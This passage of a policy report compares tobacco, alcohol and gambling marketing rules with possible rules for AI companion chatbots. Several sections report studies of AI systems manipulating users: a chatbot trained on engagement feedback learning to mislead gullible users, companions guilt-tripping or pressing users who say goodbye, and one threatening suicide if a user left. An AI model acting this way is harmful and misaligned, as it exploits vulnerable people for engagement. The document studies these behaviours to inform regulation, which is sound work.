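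The index shows how little a ban on targeting can achieve. If the average person sees 100 cigarette advertisements a year, an index of 108 means the average teenager sees 108. A perfectly enforced ban on favoring teenagers would remove only eight of them. Similarly, a rule against "targeting children" with an AI companion would not stop a companion that encourages self-harm in users of every age.

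Smoking among American high school students fell steeply between 1991 and 2022, but this is weak evidence that the magazine rules worked. According to *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth*, the settlement also paid for large campaigns against youth smoking, and other tobacco policies followed.

### Limits on the share of young people in an audience

An audience limit replaces the question of what a company intended with a number. By 2003 the American alcohol industry had agreed not to advertise on television programs if it expected people under 21 to make up more than 30% of the audience. The weakness of such a limit is that a small share of a huge audience can be a great many children. Suppose a brewer advertises once during each of three programs:

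| Program | Viewers | Share under 21 | Viewers under 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football game | 10,000,000 | 12% | 1,200,000 |
| Talent show | 4,000,000 | 20% | 800,000 |
| Teen drama | 500,000 | 40% | 200,000 |

A 30% limit closes only the teen drama to advertising and removes 200,000 of the 2.2 million young viewings, or 9%. A 15% limit also closes the talent show and removes 45% in total. The football game has the most young viewers, but their share of its audience is below both limits. A cap on the number of young viewers would cover it, which is why King and Siegel's definition of a youth-oriented magazine included a count as well as a percentage.

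Real audiences follow the same pattern. *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* (Jernigan, Ross and colleagues, 2013) examined 196,494 alcohol advertisements shown in 25 American cities and their surrounding areas in 2010, during 40 programs popular with young people. It found that 23.7% of the advertisements broke the industry's 30% limit. But two-thirds of young people's exposure came from advertisements that obeyed the limit, so full compliance would have cut exposure on these programs by a third. A 15% limit would have cut it by 54%. Both estimates assume that companies would not have moved the advertisements elsewhere.

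Companies later came much closer to full compliance. In 2017 and 2018, underage viewers saw alcohol advertisements on cable television 28.5 billion times, and only 2.3% of those exposures broke the industry's guidelines, according to the review *Too young to pour*. Abt Global's *Youth Exposed Hundreds of Millions of Times to Noncompliant Alcohol* reports that a few brands, programs and times of day account for most of the violations. Stricter enforcement would therefore be fairly easy, but it would leave nearly 98% of the exposure in place. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2017) reviewed 96 publications and found that young people's exposure had risen over time even as companies complied better with the limits.

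A limit on the share of the audience under 18 would work even less well for a general-purpose chatbot. If 5% of a chatbot's 500 million users are under 18, it meets any limit that regulators have used for television, even though 25 million children use it. A small role-playing app with 100,000 users, 40% of them under 18, would fail with 40,000 young users. A rule for AI should be based on the number of young users who receive harmful content, not their share of the audience.

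### Britain's "strong appeal" test

Until October 1, 2022, British gambling advertisements could not be of "particular appeal" to people under 18, so they could feature a star footballer whom adults liked just as much as children did. The test is now "strong appeal". The Advertising Standards Authority's *Don't gamble on what appeals to kids* explains that this rules out content with a significant level of appeal to under-18s, whatever adults think of it. The change fixes the flaw in the magazine and television rules, because the test no longer compares children's interest with adults'.

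Applying the test takes a lot of judgment. *Gambling ads, sport and influencers* (2023) reports that the watchdog has ruled against advertisements with star footballers, but decided that the retired players Peter Crouch and Micah Richards and the boxer Chris Eubank Jr. did not appeal strongly to young people. Updated guidance sorts celebrities into three levels of risk, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *CAP and BCAP strengthen under-18 protections for gambling and lotteries advertising* (2026). The guidance treats 100,000 followers under 18 as a sign of strong appeal, and warns that the real number of under-18 followers is likely to be higher than the recorded one because children misreport their ages.

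The rule also doesn't cover the product being advertised. Soccer itself appeals strongly to children, so a strict reading would have ended all advertising for soccer betting. iGB Affiliate's *CAP bans footballers from appearing in UK gambling ads* reports that CAP therefore said bookmakers could go on advertising it. A child watching a match may see as many betting advertisements as before, with fewer famous players in them.

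The exposure figures also don't show what the test achieved. British children saw an average of 3.0 gambling advertisements a week on television in 2010 and 1.8 in 2023, according to the ASA's *Children's exposure to age-restricted TV ads continues to decline*. Most of that period came before the new test, and the ASA attributes much of the fall to changing media habits. Children now see many advertisements online. Focus Gaming News' *UK advertising watchdog sees improvements in age controls* reports that 97 children monitored by the ASA for a week received 435 advertisements for alcohol, gambling and other age-restricted products, or about four and a half each.

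A strong-appeal test could work for the fixed parts of an AI companion, such as its name, picture and personality, because a regulator can examine them before launch. The conversation is harder to test because a chatbot that adapts to a 13-year-old's jokes and favorite games will appeal strongly to that child, even if its advertising and opening screen look entirely adult. Existing advertising rules do not cover the conversation. In a ruling, ASA (2025) objected to advertisements for an AI chatbot that portrayed its character as under 18, but the regulator's advertising powers do not extend to what the character says to a user.

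### Why heavy gamblers matter so much to a bookmaker

Most people at higher risk from gambling advertising are adults, and they may respond to it more than others do. A 2025 review by McGrane and others, *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, found that the link between advertising and betting may be stronger among higher-risk gamblers. In *Mapping Youth Awareness of Sports Betting Advertising*, higher-risk young gamblers also recalled more betting advertisements, especially from personalized media.

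Much of this evidence has the same weakness as the alcohol surveys, because it relies on what gamblers remember and report. People with a gambling problem may also blame advertisements more readily than other gamblers do, so the difference in response could be smaller than it looks. The World Cup study by McGrane and colleagues did not rely on memories of advertisements, although the men reported their own bets. But the researchers estimated one effect for their whole sample and did not compare men at high and low risk.

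The evidence on revenue is much firmer. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, obtained a year of records for 139,152 British accounts at seven large gambling companies. They ranked customers by the total amount they staked and calculated how much of the companies' net revenue came from each group:

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of net revenue |
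|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | 66.9% |
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.5% |

Heavy spending is an imperfect sign of harm. Everyone in the top 1% staked more than £70,000 in the year, but they won most of it back, and Forrest and McHale put their typical loss at a few thousand pounds, which a rich customer can afford. In a Finnish survey cited in the review *Gambling consumption and harm*, the 2.8% of gamblers with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8% of spending. On average, each spent about eight times as much as other gamblers. Nearly half of them were among the top 4.2% of spenders, but most of those top spenders did not have a gambling problem.

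The overlap is still large enough to distort a company's incentives. If a protective measure halved the losses of the top 1%, the British companies would lose about 19% of their revenue. Doubling the losses of the bottom half would bring back only 0.5%. A manager who wants to protect heavy gamblers therefore has to give up revenue that ordinary customers cannot replace. Spending is even more concentrated on some sites outside national regulation. In a 2019 study of Norwegians, the 2.1% with a gambling problem accounted for 17% of turnover on legal gambling and 46% on foreign sites, according to *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*.

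An AI company's income may depend less on its heaviest users than a bookmaker's does. When a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, heavy use raises the company's costs but not its income. A company that sells advertisements or charges by use is more like a bookmaker, because it earns more from heavy users. But rewarding a chatbot for engagement during training can create a similar problem under any pricing. If 5% of users hold half of all conversations and press the feedback button as often per conversation as other people, they supply half of the clicks, and the training adapts the chatbot largely to them.

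### Who becomes dependent on a chatbot

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments to learn how people describe chatbot dependence. They found three patterns. Some people kept returning to role-played stories, some to a companion they treated as a friend or partner, and some to an endless series of questions and answers. The last group may be using ordinary assistants, so a rule limited to companion apps might not cover them.

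In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of addiction in the text. Companions in the romantic partner role were often associated with using the chatbot to manage mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Disruption of daily life, including damage to offline relationships, was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), so a role that sounds useful does not guarantee safety.

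Because of how they selected posts, neither study can show how many users become dependent, though the posts are better evidence of the forms dependence takes. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they were bound to find people who thought they had a problem. Agarwal and colleagues did not search for addiction, but they chose communities devoted to companions, and 62% of their posts came from a single Replika forum. They took only posts with a popularity score above 25 from the Character.AI forum, which probably favors dramatic stories. People who use a chatbot without trouble have little reason to write about it, and some people in serious trouble will not write in public.

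Other research that Shen and colleagues summarize links problematic use to loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem, depression and a fear of abandonment in relationships. It is unclear which causes which, since lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Critics argue that there is too little evidence of damage to people's lives to justify the word "addiction". A regulator can leave that dispute to psychiatrists, because advice that worsens someone's depression is harmful whether or not the person is addicted. But these links are a serious problem for protections based on age alone, since a lonely 45-year-old would pass every age check.

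### How a 1% average can hide a 50% rate

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 2% of them, or 20,000 people, are at higher risk. It gives them harmful advice half the time they ask for advice, and gives everyone else good advice. This is the pattern that Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot learned, with the rate of harm simplified. If everyone asks equally often, the overall rate is:

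0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0% = 1%

Suppose a chatbot with a million users gives harmful advice half the time to 20,000 identifiable people at higher risk, and never to anyone else. Its average rate is 1%, the same as that of a chatbot that gives harmful advice 1% of the time to everyone. A regulator who requires a rate below 2% would pass both, although the first is dangerous to those 20,000 people. The average also hides changes over time. If an update raised the rate among higher-risk users from 50% to 60%, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.2%, which a company could easily mistake for random variation.

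Testing by subgroup means measuring the rate of harmful replies separately for each group of users and setting a limit for each. Relevant groups include children, people who mention an addiction, people in distress and the heaviest users. The test needs enough conversations from each group to estimate its rate reliably. If a tester finds no harmful replies in 20 conversations with suicidal users, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With none in 300 conversations, the maximum falls to about 1%.

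A random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include 300 from a group that makes up 2% of users. Forrest and McHale had the same problem with frequent gamblers, so they oversampled them. They asked each company for 20,000 accounts, with 7,000 reserved for people who had gambled on at least 100 days, and weighted the results so that the totals represented all customers. An AI company could do the same with its heaviest users, and add written test conversations for groups it cannot identify from its records.

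### Age checks, signs of distress and safer defaults

Once a company knows that some users are at higher risk, it can try to identify them or make the product safer for everyone. Each approach has a different cost:

| Protection | Who benefits | Cost to privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check | Children the check identifies | Adults may also have to prove their age | Children can use an adult's account, and adults at risk get no protection |
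| Signs of distress | Anyone who reveals a problem | The company analyzes intimate conversations | Misses people who hide a problem and flags people without one |
| Safer default | Everyone | No extra data needed | Some users get more caution than they need |

An age check suits features that are wrong for any child, such as sexual role-play. Asking users for their birthday costs little but is easy to evade, as the British warning about followers' ages suggests. Checking an identity document is harder to evade, but it creates records that someone could steal and burdens every adult who uses the service. A company can reduce these problems by having a separate organization check the document and report only whether the person is over 18, though a child could still borrow a parent's phone.

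Detecting distress protects adults too, but when few users are at higher risk, many alarms are false. Suppose a detector identifies 80% of the 20,000 higher-risk users in the example and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980,000. It flags 16,000 people correctly and 49,000 by mistake, so about three in four alarms are false, and it misses 4,000 people who need help. Whether this error rate is acceptable depends on how the company responds to an alarm. A gentler reply or a helpline number does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user. Locking the account or contacting a relative could do real damage, so the company should require much stronger evidence before doing either.

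Gambling regulators have tried or proposed similar approaches. Forrest and McHale describe a German limit of €1,000 a month on deposits for online sports betting, which applies to every customer across all licensed companies. The British government proposed detailed financial checks on customers who lose £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. The German rule requires no judgment about who is vulnerable, but it restricts people who can afford to lose more. The British checks would not affect most customers, but they would happen only after someone had lost the money. Belgium set a limit of €200 a week on each website and let customers apply for an exemption.

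A protective default with exemptions is the best model for most chatbots. By default, the chatbot would not encourage gambling, drug use or self-harm in any user, and no engagement reward would shape its replies on personal matters. Adults could prove their age to unlock restricted features, so only those who wanted them would give up any privacy. British gambling rules already work this way in part, since the strong-appeal test does not apply where an advertiser can all but guarantee that no one under 18 will see the advertisement.

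The main objection to a cautious default is that it treats every adult like a patient. Someone who asks how to take a drug more safely needs a frank answer, and a refusal could be dangerous. The default should therefore restrict encouragement but leave information available. McGrane and colleagues also argue for protecting everyone. Most gambling harm, they say, comes from the many people at low or moderate risk, so small changes across the population can bring large benefits. This argument may not hold for a chatbot that harms only 2% of its users, but a company seldom knows in advance whether harm will be concentrated or widespread.

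Detection is still useful in addition to the default, because a person in crisis needs more than the absence of bad advice. But information about vulnerability is just as useful for exploiting it. A betting company can use its records to identify who needs a financial check and who would respond to a bonus. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, short notes about users' gullibility were enough for the chatbot to learn whom to mislead. A company that adds a distress score to a model trained on an engagement reward could be giving it the same kind of information.

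The safest arrangement is to keep the score out of training, ranking and advertising, use it only to trigger protective steps, and delete it soon afterward. An auditor can check the result by running the same conversations with the distress flag on and off. If the rate of harmful replies falls from 3% to 1% when the flag is on, the flag is protecting people. If the rate rises to 6%, the company should remove the flag from the model at once and find out how the model learned to respond that way.

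## Limiting direct messages, bonuses and prompts to return

A betting company has its customers' phone numbers and a record of every bet they have placed. An hour before kickoff, it can text a customer about their favorite team and offer a bonus for betting that night. Companion apps can contact users just as privately, and can also make emotional appeals to users who try to end a conversation.

### Why a text message differs from a billboard

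Unlike the owner of a billboard, the sender of a text can choose to reach people when they are most likely to act. Hing, Rockloff and colleagues (2024) interviewed staff from Australian betting companies, regulators and support services for *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm*. Some companies used emails to build anticipation for an event, then texted offers closer to the start to create urgency.

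Companies also tailor messages to past behavior. Of 678 messages that bettors forwarded to the researchers, 12.4% were reminders that a team, player or horse the customer had backed before was about to compete. Several companies wrote to people who had stopped betting, to try to win them back before their accounts lapsed after 12 months. An AI companion can send more personal messages than these, because its users tell it about their families, fears and plans.

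About half of the messages promoted an inducement, and 95% of those inducements offered bonus bets. A bonus bet is credit the customer has to gamble, so it rewards immediate use and is worth nothing if the bet loses. Even so, roughly half of the bettors in Hing and colleagues' survey agreed that inducements made their betting safer.

Inducements can also lead people to make riskier bets. *Gambling Ads in Focus in Italy and Spain* (2019), from the regulators' association IAGR, describes an earlier Australian study in which bettors chose longer odds when a bet came with an inducement. This may be partly because many bonus bets pay out the winnings but not the stake. At fair odds, a $10 bonus bet on a 50% chance wins $10 half the time, so it is worth $5 on average. On a 10% chance it wins $90 one time in ten, so it is worth $9. Customers therefore get more from the bonus by betting on less likely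 outcomes, and they may carry the habit over to bets with their own money.

### What happened when bettors opted out

People who receive more betting messages bet more. The review *Gambling Marketing Strategies and the Internet* describes a 2018 study in which 98 sports bettors received an average of 3.7 emails and 2.3 texts in a week, while 104 horse-racing bettors received 6.5 emails and 4.3 texts. Bettors who received more messages were more likely to intend to bet the next day. In 4,020 survey responses, Hing and colleagues found that each additional message was associated with more bets, more spending and more harm. But companies send the most messages to their most active customers, so these associations don't show that the messages caused the betting.

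Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tested this with an experiment in 2023. They recruited regular Australian bettors who were willing to opt out of direct marketing, then randomly chose some of them to do it. For two weeks, participants reported their bets, spending and harms every 48 hours. The harms came from a list of ten, such as feeling distressed about betting. The analysis compared 96 people who had opted out with 131 who had not:

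| Outcome | Still receiving messages | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets in two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Spending in two weeks | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms per 48-hour survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

The main weakness is that the study lost many participants from only one group. Those assigned to opt out had to send proof that they had done so, and the researchers excluded the 151 who did not, about three in five. The control group had no such task. Suppose that messages have no effect, and that people who would send proof place 9.6 bets in two weeks while everyone else places 14.4. The opt-out group, which contains only people who sent proof, would average 9.6. The control group, where 40% of people would have sent proof if asked, would average 12.5. Rockloff and colleagues reported these same averages, so selection alone could explain the whole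 difference in bets.

The two groups were similar in age, gender and gambling risk, which makes such a large gap in their habits less likely but does not rule it out. Comparing everyone by assigned group, whether or not they gave proof, would have avoided the problem. Opting out may also have given some people the idea of taking a break, and the difference in the number of bets shrank over the two weeks. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance. However, some people who opted out probably still received a few messages, which would make the measured effect too small.

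Direct messages probably increase betting among regular customers, since that result fits both the survey evidence and the World Cup study of television advertisements. The 67% reduction in harm is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

### Spain's limits on marketing to new customers

Spain restricted gambling bonuses nationwide through Royal Decree 958/2020, which came into force in stages between November 2020 and August 2021. According to *Spanish Gambling Study Shows Impact Of Stricter Betting Rules*, the decree banned promotions aimed at new customers, sponsorship of sports teams and the use of celebrities. It also confined advertising on television, radio and video platforms to between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.

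Aonso-Diego, García-Pérez and Krotter (2025), in *Impact of Spanish gambling regulations on online gambling behavior and marketing strategies*, analyzed the Spanish regulator's data through 2023. They used a SARIMA model, which predicts a series of figures from its earlier values and its seasonal pattern, and adjusted for the pandemic. The effect of the decree is the gap between what happened and what the earlier trend would have produced:

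| Outcome | Estimated effect of the decree |
|---|---|
| New accounts | 263,000 fewer |
| Active accounts | No clear effect |
| Deposits | No clear effect |
| Money bet | €216 million less |
| Spending on advertising | €20 million less |
| Spending on bonuses | €2.6 million less |
| Spending on sponsorship | €5.3 million less |

People who already gamble also open new accounts, but the researchers treat new accounts as new gamblers. Nearly 60% of the Australian bettors in Hing and colleagues' survey had accounts with more than one company, and bettors say they open extra accounts to collect inducements. Once Spain banned welcome offers, existing gamblers had less reason to open another account. Some of the missing 263,000 accounts may therefore have been extra accounts for existing gamblers, which would also help explain why the number of active accounts hardly changed.

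The decree introduced several restrictions within a year, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the bonus ban. It also has no comparison country, and betting during and after the pandemic was unusually hard to predict. Aonso-Diego and colleagues expect the decree to affect active accounts and deposits in the long run. This is plausible if the decree mainly reduces uptake, but their data cannot confirm it.

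In April 2024, Spain's Supreme Court struck down parts of the decree. Gambling companies could again use celebrities, offer promotions to new customers and advertise on social media at any hour. The researchers criticized the ruling as another case of the industry using litigation to stop regulation. If the bonus ban had kept new accounts down, they should have risen by more than the usual trend after the ruling, but the researchers' data end too early to test this.

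*Regulatory Whack-a-mole* (Torrance, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 publications on gambling marketing restrictions in 13 jurisdictions. It found that limits on inducements had the strongest evidence of changing behavior, with lasting falls in new customers and money gambled. But companies responded by putting more effort into keeping existing customers, whom a rule on welcome bonuses alone doesn't cover.

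### What Australia's new law covers

Australia now also has a law on messages to existing customers. Its lower house passed the Gambling Reform Act on August 18, 2026, and the Senate passed it the next day. The Australian Government's *Gambling reforms 2026* (2026) confirms that the act received royal assent on August 26 and that most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The limits on inducements and a new opt-out register will start later, on dates the government has not yet set.

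Under the act, betting companies may not send inducements directly to three groups of customers, which the Australian Government's *Strongest ever gambling reforms passed* (2026) lists:

- people who signed up within the past 14 days
- people who left BetStop, the national self-exclusion register, within the past three months
- anyone the company identifies as at risk of gambling harm

Australia will require gambling companies to look for signs of risk such as rising spending, repeated deposits in one session and betting at unusual hours, according to *Australia's gambling advertising reforms* (2026), a summary by the law firm Senet. Britain has a similar rule, but the wording quoted by the law firm Harris Hagan leaves each company to define strong signs of harm in its own procedures. A company that earns most of its revenue from heavy gamblers has a reason to set a high threshold for those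 signs. Australia's list is harder to weaken because it is in the law, and the minister can add to it.

The act also bans commissions tied to a customer's gambling. Many betting companies pay affiliates, such as tipsters and comparison sites, 25% to 40% of the lifetime losses of each customer they recruit. The affiliate therefore earns more when customers lose more, even if nobody tells it to cause harm. An engagement reward can give a chatbot a similar incentive.

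A person will be able to stop betting advertisements across online platforms with one request to Australia's opt-out register. *Changes to Australian gambling advertising laws* (2026), by the law firm JWS, explains that online services carrying betting advertisements must be able to check the register continuously. Most violations carry penalties of up to A$1.82 million, and each prohibited advertisement counts as a separate violation.

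The act's restrictions on direct messages are much narrower than those Rockloff and colleagues tested. Their participants opted out of every kind of message, whereas the act bans only inducements, and only for some customers. A company can still text a new customer that a favorite team is playing tonight, and on day 15 it can add a bonus bet. Hing and colleagues concluded that banning direct marketing and the inducements it promotes would reduce betting harm, and a ban that broad would have matched the evidence more closely.

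### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps use many of the same methods to bring people back. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular ones: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded themselves following the same script in each app, from opening an account to canceling a subscription, and two researchers independently annotated most of each recording. They found 276 examples of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users' choices or information to benefit the company at users' expense.

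That total depends partly on the number of screens in each app and on where the annotators drew the line between marketing and manipulation, so the individual features are more informative. All five apps encourage regular visits, for example by sending notifications or having the character express worry after an absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day. Linky and Paradot also reward users for turning on notifications, which is like a bookmaker giving a bonus bet to anyone who agrees to receive its texts.

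The researchers also told each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Most of the characters expressed sadness or asked the user to defend the decision. Nomi's character said it valued their friendship and begged the user not to go. The researchers sent each app only one such message, so the test shows that these replies occur but not how often.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected a much larger sample of goodbyes. They had one of OpenAI's GPT models play a person chatting with companions on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four replies, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now." The researchers recorded 1,200 responses, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some companions implied that leaving would hurt them, some pressed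 the user with questions, and some carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Companions made these appeals after a very short chat, so the tactics do not require a long relationship.

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and most also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman was about to delete her app when the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another, while visiting her boyfriend, received notifications asking why she was with someone else. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself if she left.

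The study's 16 participants came mainly from Reddit, RedNote and Discord, too small and narrow a group to show how common such experiences are. But the problem extends beyond companion apps, since six of the 16 had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

None of these three studies traces the replies to an engagement reward. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had created, based on a figure in a book, so the model may have been playing the part. Removing the engagement reward from training might not stop such replies, so a regulator who wants to end them should prohibit the replies themselves.

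### From betting rules to chatbot rules

Each of the main gambling rules suggests one for AI companions, but the evidence behind them varies:

| Gambling rule | Possible AI rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can opt out of direct marketing | No unprompted messages unless the user turns them on | An experiment with bettors; the effect on chatbot users is an analogy |
| No marketing to people who have opted out or excluded themselves | No emotional appeals when a user leaves | Direct evidence that AI products make such appeals |
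| No inducements just after sign-up or self-exclusion | No rewards or prompts to return during the same periods | Mostly analogy |
| One register covers many betting companies | One request blocks companion features on every large service | Analogy only |

Rockloff and colleagues' experiment also suggests why unprompted messages should be off by default. All participants had agreed in principle to opt out, yet most of those assigned to do so never sent proof. Some may have opted out without reporting it, but when a protection takes this much effort, many people who want it won't get it. Australian regulators told Hing and colleagues that betting companies build consent to marketing into account sign-up and sometimes make customers unsubscribe from texts and emails separately. An AI rule should require consent separate from sign-up and a single switch covering all channels, and it should ban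 companies from paying users to turn messages on. It should still allow reminders the user has requested, such as to take medicine.

An AI company could test the effect of unprompted messages by turning them off for a random half of its new users. Its records would show who received the messages, so nobody would have to send proof.

The ban on emotional appeals is the limit best supported by evidence on AI, and users would lose very little from it. When someone says goodbye, cancels or deletes an account, the chatbot would be allowed to wish them well and confirm the request, but not to claim to be hurt, demand a reason or hint at a secret it was about to share. The rule needs an exception for a goodbye that suggests suicide, when the chatbot should ask whether the person is safe and offer help.

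Follow-up questions are harder to regulate. Chen and Hiniker describe a companion chatbot that told a student leaving for school that it wanted to hear about his day that evening. A friend might say the same thing. Banning all such questions would make chatbots worse at ordinary conversation, so the rule should apply only after the user has said they are leaving.

An auditor could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' procedure. If 200 test goodbyes to an app produce no appeals to stay, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1.5%. The test should include cancellations and accounts with months of saved conversations, because those conversations give a companion app more personal details to use in its appeals.

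The case for a cooling-off period is weaker. The Spanish study cannot separate the effect of restricting welcome bonuses from the effects of the other restrictions, and Australia's 14-day rule has not yet started. Two weeks may also be too short for AI companions, since 12 of the 16 relationships in Chen and Hiniker's study had lasted at least three months. A permanent ban on rewards for opening a companion app every day, covering all users, would make more sense. A pause for people who return after excluding themselves is easier to justify, because they have already said they want to stop. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants reopened her old app several years after leaving, and the companion told her it had missed her.

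Self-exclusion across services is the hardest rule to transfer to AI. Betting companies generally have to verify their customers' identities, while many chatbots require only an email address, which a user can easily replace. Stricter identity checks would fix this, but the self-exclusion register would then be a sensitive list of people who feel dependent on AI. The register could limit that risk by showing a service only whether to block a particular account, not the reason or which other services the person uses.

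The register should block companion features such as romantic role-play, affectionate personas and unprompted messages, rather than whole services, because someone who gives up an AI partner may still need the same company's chatbot for work. Each large company could start without a national register by applying a user's request to all of its own products.

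## Anticipating substitution

Forecasts of what a restriction will achieve need to allow for substitution by both users and companies. A gambler who self-excludes from every licensed bookmaker can open an account with an illegal one, and a person who blocks companion features on every large AI service can still download a companion app from a small developer. Companies shift their advertising to places a rule doesn't cover, or display a brand without naming the product.

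### How much of a cut survives

A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

net reduction = gross reduction × (1 − share displaced)

The gross reduction is the percentage of prior exposure that the rule removes. The share displaced is the fraction of the removed exposure that reappears elsewhere. If a rule removes 60% of the betting advertisements people see, and half of those reappear elsewhere, the net reduction is 60% × (1 − 0.5), or 30%.

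This assumes that a displaced advertisement has the same effect as the one it replaced, which may not hold if text messages replace a billboard. To allow for this, multiply the share displaced by the relative potency of the new promotion, meaning its effect per exposure compared with the old:

| Potency of the displaced half | Net change in effect |
|---|---|
| Half as strong | 45% lower |
| Equally strong | 30% lower |
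| Twice as strong | No change |
| Three times as strong | 30% higher |

Spain offers some evidence that the potency of a type of marketing can change. Research reviewed by Torrance and colleagues estimated that each euro gambling companies spent on bonuses was associated with €1.60 in deposits. The 2020 decree weakened most links between marketing and deposits, but the link with bonuses appeared to grow stronger. Companies may have redirected their bonuses from new customers to existing ones, who respond more, or they may spend more on bonuses in months when people were going to bet more anyway.

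### Where the cigarette money went

In 1970, the last year before the American broadcast ban, television and radio took 61% of cigarette companies' promotional spending. The FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023) shows where the money was five years later:

| Type of promotion | 1970 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | $219.8 million | Banned |
| Newspapers | $14.0 million | $104.5 million |
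| Magazines | $50.0 million | $131.2 million |
| Outdoor advertising | $7.3 million | $84.3 million |
| Displays in shops | $11.7 million | $35.3 million |
| Promotional allowances | $33.8 million | $72.0 million |
| Everything else | $24.4 million | $64.0 million |
| Total | $361.0 million | $491.3 million |

Consumer prices rose by nearly 40% over those five years, so the 1975 budget was worth about as much as the 1970 one. Measured by spending, the companies replaced almost all of what they had lost, as the theory of partial bans predicts. Cigarette sales rose by 13%, though the population was also growing.

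Spending is only a rough guide to exposure. A dollar spent on newspapers may reach fewer children than a dollar spent on television, so the ban could have reduced children's exposure without reducing total spending. The figures also can't show how much the companies would have spent on newspapers and billboards without the ban.

After the 1998 settlement, tobacco companies shifted spending from outdoor advertising to promotions in shops. Spending on outdoor advertising fell from $295 million in 1998 to $54 million in 1999, while spending on offers such as "buy one, get one free" rose from $1.56 billion to $2.56 billion. By 2001, spending on these offers had reached $4.76 billion. The first year's increase was about four times the savings on outdoor advertising, so the settlement's advertising rules cannot explain all of it. The companies had also raised prices to pay for the settlement, which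 gave them another reason to offer deals.

By 2022, the companies were spending only $3.1 million on outdoor advertising and $4.9 million on magazines. Price discounts to retailers and wholesalers accounted for $6.88 billion, or 86% of the total, which is about 79 cents for every pack sold. Discounts make smoking cheaper, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counts them among the kinds of marketing that effectively reach children. Closing the advertising channels therefore left one of the most direct forms of promotion open, and offsetting it would have required a tax or a minimum price.

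### How gambling companies adapted in 13 jurisdictions

The broadest evidence on gambling is the September 2026 review by Torrance and colleagues. They sorted restrictions into six types, covering content, timing, channels, inducements, rules set by online platforms, and near-total bans. They concluded that companies had moved their marketing in response to every type.

The British gambling industry had a rule against betting advertisements during televised matches, and at the 2022 World Cup, 80.8% of ITV's gambling advertisements ran before the match and 16% ran afterward. A 2018 Australian law banned gambling advertisements during live sports broadcasts until 8:30 p.m. but did not cover social media, where 55% of 11- to 17-year-olds in a survey said they had seen gambling marketing. Belgium's 2023 ban exempted some sports sponsorship for several years, and companies also put money into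 podcasts, live-streamed sports and their own media platforms.

However, some of the promotion that remains after a rule takes effect was already outside its scope. Before the British rule began, 77% of the gambling marketing in one analysis was within the match coverage, on pitchside boards and elsewhere, where the rule would not apply. English Premier League clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their shirts from the 2026–27 season, but studies found that these logos made up only 7% to 9% of the gambling marketing on screen, so the agreement could remove no more than about a tenth of the exposure even if none of it moved elsewhere.

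The review also counts rule-breaking as evidence that restrictions fail. About three-quarters of American gambling companies' ordinary social media posts broke the industry's code, while their paid advertisements followed every rule the researchers checked. This is an enforcement problem, which a broader code would not fix. A regulator needs to know whether promotion moved elsewhere, was never covered by the rules or broke them, because each calls for a different remedy.

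Torrance and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that displacement was evident in all 13 jurisdictions. One of them, Nigeria, has no specific legal restrictions on gambling advertising, and the Nigerian study measured students' exposure and harm. Most of the research looked at one place at one time, so it cannot show how much promotion would have appeared without the rule. The reviewers acknowledge that it also cannot show whether companies get around broad restrictions more or less easily than narrow ones. The review is good evidence that regulators should expect adaptation, but it does not estimate the share displaced, so it provides no number for the formula.

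A second review, *Sports sponsorship, gambling bans, and regulatory compliance* (Obiol-Anaya, Vargas-Chaves and Cardenas-Gonzales, 2026), is more favorable to broad laws. It concluded from 29 studies that comprehensive bans reduce exposure and new registrations, while partial rules mostly displace marketing. But it classes Spain's decree as a complete ban, when the decree still allowed late-night television advertising. The contrast between comprehensive and partial bans is therefore less clear than the review suggests.

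### Promoting a brand without naming the product

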